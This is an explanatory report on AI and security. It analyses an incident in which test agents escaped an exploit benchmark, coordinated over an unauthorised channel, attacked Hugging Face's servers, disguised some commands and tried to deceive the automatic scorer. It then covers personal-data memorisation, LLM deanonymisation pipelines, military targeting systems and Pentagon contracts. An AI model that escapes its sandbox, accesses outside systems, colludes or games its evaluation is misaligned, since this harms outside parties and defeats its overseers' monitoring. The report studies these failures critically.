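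The models left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

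Several of OpenAI's choices made the intrusion more likely. The company was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber requests and switched off the filters that customers' requests pass through. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. The agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some became more likely to try methods outside the rules the longer they worked. OpenAI later found that it had rewarded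 some agents in training for probing systems outside their tasks, and that such probing increased during one of the research model's training runs.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the unauthorised channel, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the channel |
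| 27 June | A security alert led staff to unusual activity by agents taking the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

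The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered the attack about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used the models for programming and less in research tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

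### Dangerous autonomy or negligence

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack and divided up the work, and some ran experiments that might spoil their own results but would help the others. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were trying to get the answers.

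Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, saw the incident as a sign of dangerous autonomy. PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) quotes her personal view that, compared with cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said more narrowly in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

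Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told PBS that the incident showed negligence because OpenAI had built these abilities on purpose, given the agents an impossible task, and put them in an insecure environment without monitoring. She argues that calling the agents "rogue" excuses the company and advertises its models as powerful. She compares the incident to a nuclear reaction getting out of control, which nobody would take as evidence that the power plant was intelligent. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that people had decided to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions.

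OpenAI's account supports the charge of negligence. The company resumed its cyber tests two days after learning that agents had taken control of one of its services. Khlaaf goes too far in saying there was no monitoring, since security tools raised several alerts. But the alerts hardly weaken the charge, because OpenAI's staff saw them and allowed the testing to continue. If METR is right that the impossible tasks were an unintended defect in ExploitGym, OpenAI also did not set them just to see what would happen.

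Cools's claim that the system followed its instructions does not fit the evidence. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit particular programs on a test system, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but still aimed to solve its task. METR found other agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Negligence explains how the agents could escape, but not why hundreds of them then cooperated in the attack.

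The evidence supports Cotra's concern about autonomy, but her comparison with a takeover is much harder to justify. There is no agreed scale on which an incident could be halfway to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they sometimes got in one another's way. Many had already obtained a passing answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their methods. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, also found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software of its programming product. If the result is correct, much of the danger came from the way OpenAI set up the test, although an attacker would have no reason to include such instructions.

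METR's investigation could not settle the question of negligence. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

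Khlaaf objects that METR did not have the system logs and relied on the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts also recorded the agents' actions. But in about 7% of them, an agent had disguised a command it ran, at least on a small scale, so separate logs would have been a valuable check.

Further accidents soon showed that more than one company had this problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gone beyond the limits of tests run by AISI and Irregular. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access but did not tell them exactly how they could use it. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. At Irregular, a faulty setting left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. None of these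 incidents required a sophisticated escape, so they support Khlaaf's emphasis on careful engineering more than Cotra's fear of a takeover.

### The race between repair and attack

Defenders can also create danger by finding a flaw, because they then have to repair it before attackers learn how to use it. Suppose researchers use a general-purpose model to find a critical flaw in a programming language that millions of websites run on, and the language's developers publish a fix. Every website owner then has to install it, and an attacker with one working exploit can threaten all those who haven't.

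A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench suggest that a capable model can often use that information to develop a full attack. According to OpenAI, its agents took control of the machine they were running on on 19 July, because its version of Linux had not yet been updated to fix a recently published flaw. The agents adapted an exploit that was already public.

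Leaving such flaws undiscovered would not be safer, because an attacker with a similar model might find them first and tell nobody. A lack of reported mass attacks in the first days after a fix is only partly reassuring, since quiet attacks on a few valuable targets could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Two forecasts and the events that followed

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about the most advanced AI models, saying that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in "months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) presents the warning as a forecast of attacks to come, but Anthropic had reported an AI-powered cyberattack campaign seven months earlier.

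That forecast has held up well. Within about a month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Taiwan was investigating attacks by AI agents. By December, newer OpenAI models could also complete AISI's Zero Energy range.

The *New York Times* reported on 4 December that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers allegedly reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Bosch's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that US officials believe the intrusions involved ARTEX, an AI-powered tool that automates attacks, and that the Department of Agriculture was another victim. ARTEX's developer had withdrawn the tool on 8 October, but modified copies and a paid edition remained in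 use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

The Five Eyes warning came amid concern that China and other hostile states might rapidly catch up with American AI. The ARTEX case could support that concern if investigators confirm who was responsible and how much the tool contributed. The Taiwan operation supports it only weakly, because the agents succeeded by exploiting basic security mistakes.

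The other forecast, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. Harvard's Belfer Center published it on 15 October. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur.

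None of the incidents described here was a terrorist attack, so they can't confirm or refute predictions about what form one would take. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the paper's concern about developers' mistakes, because OpenAI's decisions contributed to a serious attack that no person had planned. It provides much less evidence about terrorists, who would also need access to a capable model and the skill to direct it at a target.

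## Personal data in training and military targeting

To find someone, an armed force needs much the same information that websites and advertisers collect, such as a name, phone number, workplace and list of contacts. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf et al., October 2024) argues that companies have trained commercial AI models on so much of this information that the models can help armies find and follow people. Several later experiments have measured how much information about individuals models retain and how well the models can identify people.

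### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Companies train commercial models on personal data that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers.
2. This data has intelligence value, even if someone first collected it to sell advertisements or answer searches.
3. Models can reveal the data to people who know how to extract it, or use it to draw conclusions about individuals and groups.
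4. The models are widely available.
5. Commercial models therefore spread ISTAR capability to armed forces and to their adversaries.

Critics argue that policymakers have focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so have chosen controls that don't address the military use of personal data in trained models. In 2024, almost no existing model had used enough computation in training to require its developer to report to the US government. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect personal data either, because attackers can extract training data through ordinary queries. A separate 2024 US order restricted bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to certain countries, but it did not cover models trained on that data. The criticism is fair even if one thinks the danger from biological weapons is real, because rules about weapon-making knowledge don't protect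 personal data such as home addresses.

Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from the training of commercial models and separating military systems from those models. The separation is partly for security, because an adversary can plant malicious text on websites that companies scrape, and no army can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial model.

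A model can reveal or use personal data in three ways. Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know where a woman works. If the model's training data included her employer's staff page, the model may repeat it. If not, the officer can give the model her emails or let it search the web, and it may find the answer there. Even if no document names her employer, the model may infer that she works at a hospital from her remarks about night shifts and a helipad. Removing personal data from training would stop the model from repeating the staff page, but it could still find her workplace in the emails or on the web, or infer it from her remarks.

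*Mind the Gap* discusses these routes without distinguishing between them, and several of its examples depend on data supplied when the model is used. One company advertised a system that writes targeting reports from public sources fed into it. In another case, a face recognition service found web pages about a stranger, and a model extracted the person's name and job from them.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish models that store data from those that search for it or infer it. They asked ChatGPT's research tool for the name of someone's pet cat, and it found the answer in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy they reviewed, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) likewise separates attacks that exploit memorisation from those that rely on reasoning about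 the text the model is given.

### Personal data in the training material

The best-supported premise is that training data includes personal information. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. They also estimated that the automatic face-blurring tool supplied with the collection, which users can switch off, missed at least 100 million real faces.

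Companies often don't disclose their training data, so Hong and colleagues could not establish which commercial models used CommonPool. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an older collection that the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used. According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were also training on consumers' chats by default, although users could opt out and some paying customers had more protection.

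The intelligence value of this material varies much more than *Mind the Gap* suggests. A résumé gives an employer, a phone number and often an address, but all three may be out of date by the time a developer trains a model on it. Armies that track individuals want current information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the digital tools Israel used in Gaza apparently relied on continuing surveillance of the whole population, including tracking the locations of mobile phones. It considered even this location data too imprecise for deciding where to strike, because people in a war zone change phones and the usual tracking methods are inexact.

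### What models remember

A model has memorised a passage if training has made it unusually likely to produce that passage. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested extraction on seven small open models. They gave each model the 200 tokens that preceded an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on an English web page, and counted a leak only if the model's continuation matched the original exactly. They then repeated the test with the text translated into four other languages. The table gives the number of leaks for three of the models.

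| Model and language of the prompt | Twitter handles (of 9,005) | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, English | 1,020 | 726 | 495 |
| GPT-J 6B, French | 426 | 121 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 548 | 329 | 388 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, French | 492 | 195 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 591 | 328 | 285 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, French | 479 | 210 | 54 |

GPT-J, which was trained on the collection these pages came from, completed about one in six of the phone numbers. The multilingual models, Llama and Qwen, leaked less in English, but their leakage dropped less after translation. A safeguard that works only in English would therefore leave much of the data exposed.

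These results assume an attacker with an unusual advantage, the exact text that precedes a phone number. Someone who has that text usually has the page too, and can read the number there. Extraction therefore helps mainly when the page has disappeared or its owner has deleted the number. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English text, the models leaked about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. Rewording it in another language cut the leaks to about a tenth.

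Some of the apparent leaks may also be good guesses. A model that sees a person's full name and employer can often work out their email address without having read it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for this by running the same procedure on text that the model can't have trained on. With Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably ordinary prediction. Email addresses and phone numbers are short too, so the same problem could affect the counts in the table. The phone numbers are probably better evidence of memorisation than the email addresses, because their digits are hard to guess unless the number also appears earlier on the page.

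Cooper and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which a model has memorised passages that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave 50-token passages tiny probabilities that were still too high to explain without memorisation. The lowest threshold for inferring memorisation was about 10⁻²⁷, so an attacker might need about 10²⁷ attempts to extract a passage with a probability near that threshold.

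*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) investigated what causes memorisation by training pairs of models that differed only in some inserted text, including made-up biographies. Some biographies appeared once and others up to 256 times. After 16 repetitions, a model with 8 billion parameters could supply a missing detail almost every time if the attacker already knew most of the other facts about the person. Attackers who knew only the name did much worse. Training on five times as much other text weakened memorisation. Smaller models that saw the biographies only in the first quarter of training no longer retained them at the end.

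Wei and colleagues also inserted some biographies in many different wordings. The models could still supply the facts, and when repetition was high, the larger model answered name-only questions better than after seeing exact copies. So the drop that Nazare and colleagues found after rewording may not apply to facts that appear on the web in many wordings. Models probably recall best the people described on many pages, and an intelligence service could look those people up with a search engine. A private person mentioned once in trillions of words of training text is much less exposed.

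Commercial models can also leak long passages of their training data despite their safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports obtaining two entire books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiments covered only 14 books, and these two are widely copied and quoted online, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model memorizes about a private individual.

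### Identifying people from what they write

The evidence on inference is more worrying. Staab and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary online text with high accuracy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to name the writer.

The researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. One model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. A separate agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the other 87. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

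The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine to be correct but could not fully verify them.

For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a system with four stages. A model first summarises the identifying details in each person's posts. The system then converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the accounts whose numbers are closest. Next, a model compares the best candidates and picks one match or none. Finally, the model rates its confidence so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches.

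The researchers used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, the system correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. It matched 4.4% without the reasoning stage, and an older statistical method matched 0.1%.

People who reveal more are easier to find. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match users across them. At 90% precision (nine in ten proposed matches correct), the system found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

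Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of this success. Letting the model reason for longer raised the share of LinkedIn users found at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, which would be surprising if it were only recalling names. The researchers also suspect that LinkedIn profiles are missing from most training data, but they could not check this for the commercial models. The users in the main test were also easier to find than most because they had not tried to hide.

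These experiments support the conclusion of *Mind the Gap* better than the extraction studies do, though through a different mechanism. The models relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but they made the search cheap enough to repeat for thousands of people. Anyone with a modest budget could buy access to similar models. However, the researchers only linked accounts to names, and an army would still have to locate each person and determine whether attacking them is lawful.

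None of these studies shows whether a model trained without personal data would be worse at inferring facts about people. To recognise a city from a remark about its trams, a model needs to know about trams, not about the person who wrote the remark. Wei and colleagues come closest to testing this with their paired models, but they measure what a model learned about people in its training data, not how well it can identify strangers.

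### A model trained on intercepted conversations

In March 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was building a language model using intercepted Palestinian communications as training data (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*). The *Guardian* conducted the investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

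According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not determine whether the army had started using it. The army declined to answer specific questions but said that professionals oversaw its use of technology through a rigorous process.

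Unit 8200 first looked to commercial models. OpenAI refused to give it direct access or let it integrate a model into its offline system, though the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects that Palestinians use on the phone. Widely available models were therefore not enough in this case. The army needed more dialect data than the web contained, and it recruited reservists from technology companies who knew how to build a model for those dialects.

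A source said that even an intercepted call telling someone to come outside was useful, because it taught the model how people speak. The army also wanted a tool that could answer questions about particular people. A model might do this using intercepts it memorised in training, or by searching a separate database and summarising the results. If it searches a database, deleting someone's conversations from the training data would not stop the army from learning about them.

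The case is strong evidence that a military can treat private conversations as valuable training material. It is much weaker evidence about commercial models, because Unit 8200 got the conversations through surveillance, not from a product trained on the web.

### Gospel and Lavender

*Mind the Gap* also cites Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems that the army has used in Gaza, as a precedent for what can happen when an army uses personal data to make error-prone predictions. Khlaaf and colleagues state that neither is a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model.

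Gospel produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender gives each resident of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target. Human Rights Watch based its account of the method partly on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer, who described either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The system is trained on data about people the army already suspects, then looks for others who resemble them. Signs of resemblance may include being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones, which people fleeing a war may also do.

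The army disputes how much these systems decide. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) records that the army acknowledges a database for cross-referencing intelligence but denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. The army said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official cited in the same article said that an officer must approve every recommendation, but sources who spoke to +972 Magazine called this check a "rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how much other intelligence it combined with them, so outsiders can't tell how many deaths Lavender contributed to.

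### How false identifications outnumber true ones

Errors matter especially when an army searches a large population for a small number of people. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of one million are real targets, and a system correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
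| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies about 99% of the population correctly, yet only 8.3% of the people it flags are real targets. The general formula for that share, called precision, is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the proportion of real targets in the population, *r* is the proportion of them that the system catches, and *f* is the proportion of other people it wrongly flags. Precision is low here because the 1% error applies to 999,000 people. If the population contained 30,000 real targets, the same system would flag 27,000 of them and 9,700 other people, and about 74% of its list would be correct.

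Human review helps, but it has to be very accurate. Even if officers cleared nine out of ten wrongly flagged people and kept every real target, 999 innocent people and 900 targets would remain on the list. Officers would probably do worse if they saw only the evidence the system used or trusted the system too readily. Human Rights Watch warns that people tend to over-rely on automated results, especially under pressure to produce many targets quickly.

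The example uses invented numbers and does not estimate Lavender's performance. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had a known error rate of 10%, and Democracy Now! reported that it listed up to 37,000 people. The 10% probably refers to mistakes among the people listed, because wrongly flagging 10% of even one million civilians would put 100,000 people on the list. If so, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on who counts as a member of an armed group and how the army checked.

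The same arithmetic applies to the re-identification experiments. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find about 9% of identifiable users at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That would require the system to wrongly match no more than about one in a million users who had no match. The researchers tested only about 5,000 such users. Even if the system wrongly matched none of them, its true error rate could still be 0.06%, at which only about 1.5% of its matches would be correct. The results are convincing where most people have a match, but they don't show that the system could reliably pick a few individuals out of an entire population.

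### Separating personal data, commercial models and armies

Removing personal data from training would mainly reduce what a model memorises. It would also be hard to do well, as the 100 million unblurred faces in CommonPool suggest. A developer could search for phone and passport numbers automatically, but names and life stories appear throughout news, history and fiction, and a model trained without them would be much less useful. Removing repeated copies and training on more text would reduce memorisation with less loss of usefulness. None of these measures would stop an analyst from giving the model a file of messages, just as the models trained on filtered biology data could still answer questions when researchers supplied the missing text.

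Keeping military systems separate from commercial models could protect an army from planted data and keep its secrets from companies, but it would do little for the people the army watches. Unit 8200 built its own model for an offline system and trained it on data far more intimate than most of what a company could scrape from the web. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a model built only for military use would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

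Their broader proposals include limits on transferring personal data to third parties for intelligence work, which could restrict what governments buy from brokers and therefore what they can feed into a model. These limits would apply whether the model was commercial or military, but they would not bind a foreign army that intercepts calls.

Inference is the hardest route to block. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect attempts to identify people, because these involve summarising, searching and ranking text, which ordinary customers also do. They suggest that websites restrict bulk downloads of users' posts and detect automated scraping. This would make mass searches slower and more expensive, but an investigator interested in one person could still read their public posts.

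## Military contracts and battlefield records

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for military uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Their public statements gave few details. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described the terms in more detail, drawing on more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments. The news site obtained the documents by suing the government, and many were heavily redacted.

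### The contracts of July 2025

All four contracts have the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its strategy, and run exercises with its staff. The Pentagon may give the companies plans, briefings on missions and threats, and test sets drawn from military work. The stated hope is for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

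Suppose the Pentagon gives a company 500 old intelligence files with the correct conclusions, and the company's model gets 300 right. To refine the model, engineers could fine-tune it on similar files, which would be targeted training for a military task. They could also leave the weights unchanged and write better instructions, or connect the model to a military database. The published pages don't show which of these the companies did, or whether they used anything they learned to change the models they sell to civilians.

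Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts are good evidence of close cooperation but weaker evidence about targeting, partly because the government blacked out its descriptions of the tools it added to them later.

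An amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February 2026 allows the company to place its engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that direct operations. The contract's section on "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The xAI and Google documents have no such section, but this proves little, because The Intercept has received only OpenAI's contract for classified networks and is waiting for the others.

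In two further documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The drafts suggest that the Pentagon considered refusals a problem, but they don't show that OpenAI supplied a version that refused less often. The Pentagon's concern would be unsurprising, since EdgeRunner AI's tests found that many civilian models refuse questions soldiers commonly ask. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders can't fully check this while parts of the contract remain secret.

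The contracts also ask the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments. A company that hopes to sell the Pentagon its next model has a reason to play down that model's faults. Its forecasts could still be useful, because developers know most about what they are about to release.

### The dispute with Anthropic

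American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how this relationship broke down. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

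In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

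Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. As the district court later observed, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

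Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks also that day. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

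The law he used, written with foreign saboteurs in mind, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and the companies that run the servers test each replacement before using it.

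The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a replacement it had secretly tampered with. This is possible in principle, because a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its argument therefore depended on the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Michael weakened this claim on 4 March, the day after the designation, by emailing Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

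On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason to choose another supplier, which the court agreed the Pentagon may do, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

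The August ruling did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon had also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge that decision separately in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September a panel ruled two to one against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the dangers of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

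The two courts applied different laws, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems even though Anthropic won in California. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

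### Replacing Claude

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". In *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, Martin (2026) also reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, in its first five months.

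Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. He said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

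Michael said that Maven, the targeting system in which Claude had its best-known military role, had switched to other models "months ago", and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. If several companies' models could take over within months, Claude's work there was probably reading, sorting and summarising that any leading model can do. This suggests that the military ability came more from general progress in AI than from any special training by Anthropic. The evidence is limited, though, because Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and the replacements may have had military training of their own.

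The software around a model also affects how useful it is. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email.

### Maven and the bombing of Iran

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme for computer vision, the use of software to recognise objects in images. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes how the project's algorithms search satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets and track their movements. The Maven Smart System, a separate product made by the data company Palantir, usually combines these detections with other information to speed up targeting. Claude was one component of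 Palantir's system, where it helped to sort and analyse intelligence, so a target that came from Maven didn't necessarily come from Claude.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. According to a March *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Anthropic's models for "target identification" among other tasks. Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. His complaint is a first-hand acknowledgement that Claude was in those systems, but it does not describe what Claude did there.

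The US and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Officers could have spent longer than that on each target, since planners could have chosen many of them long before the war and many teams can work at once.

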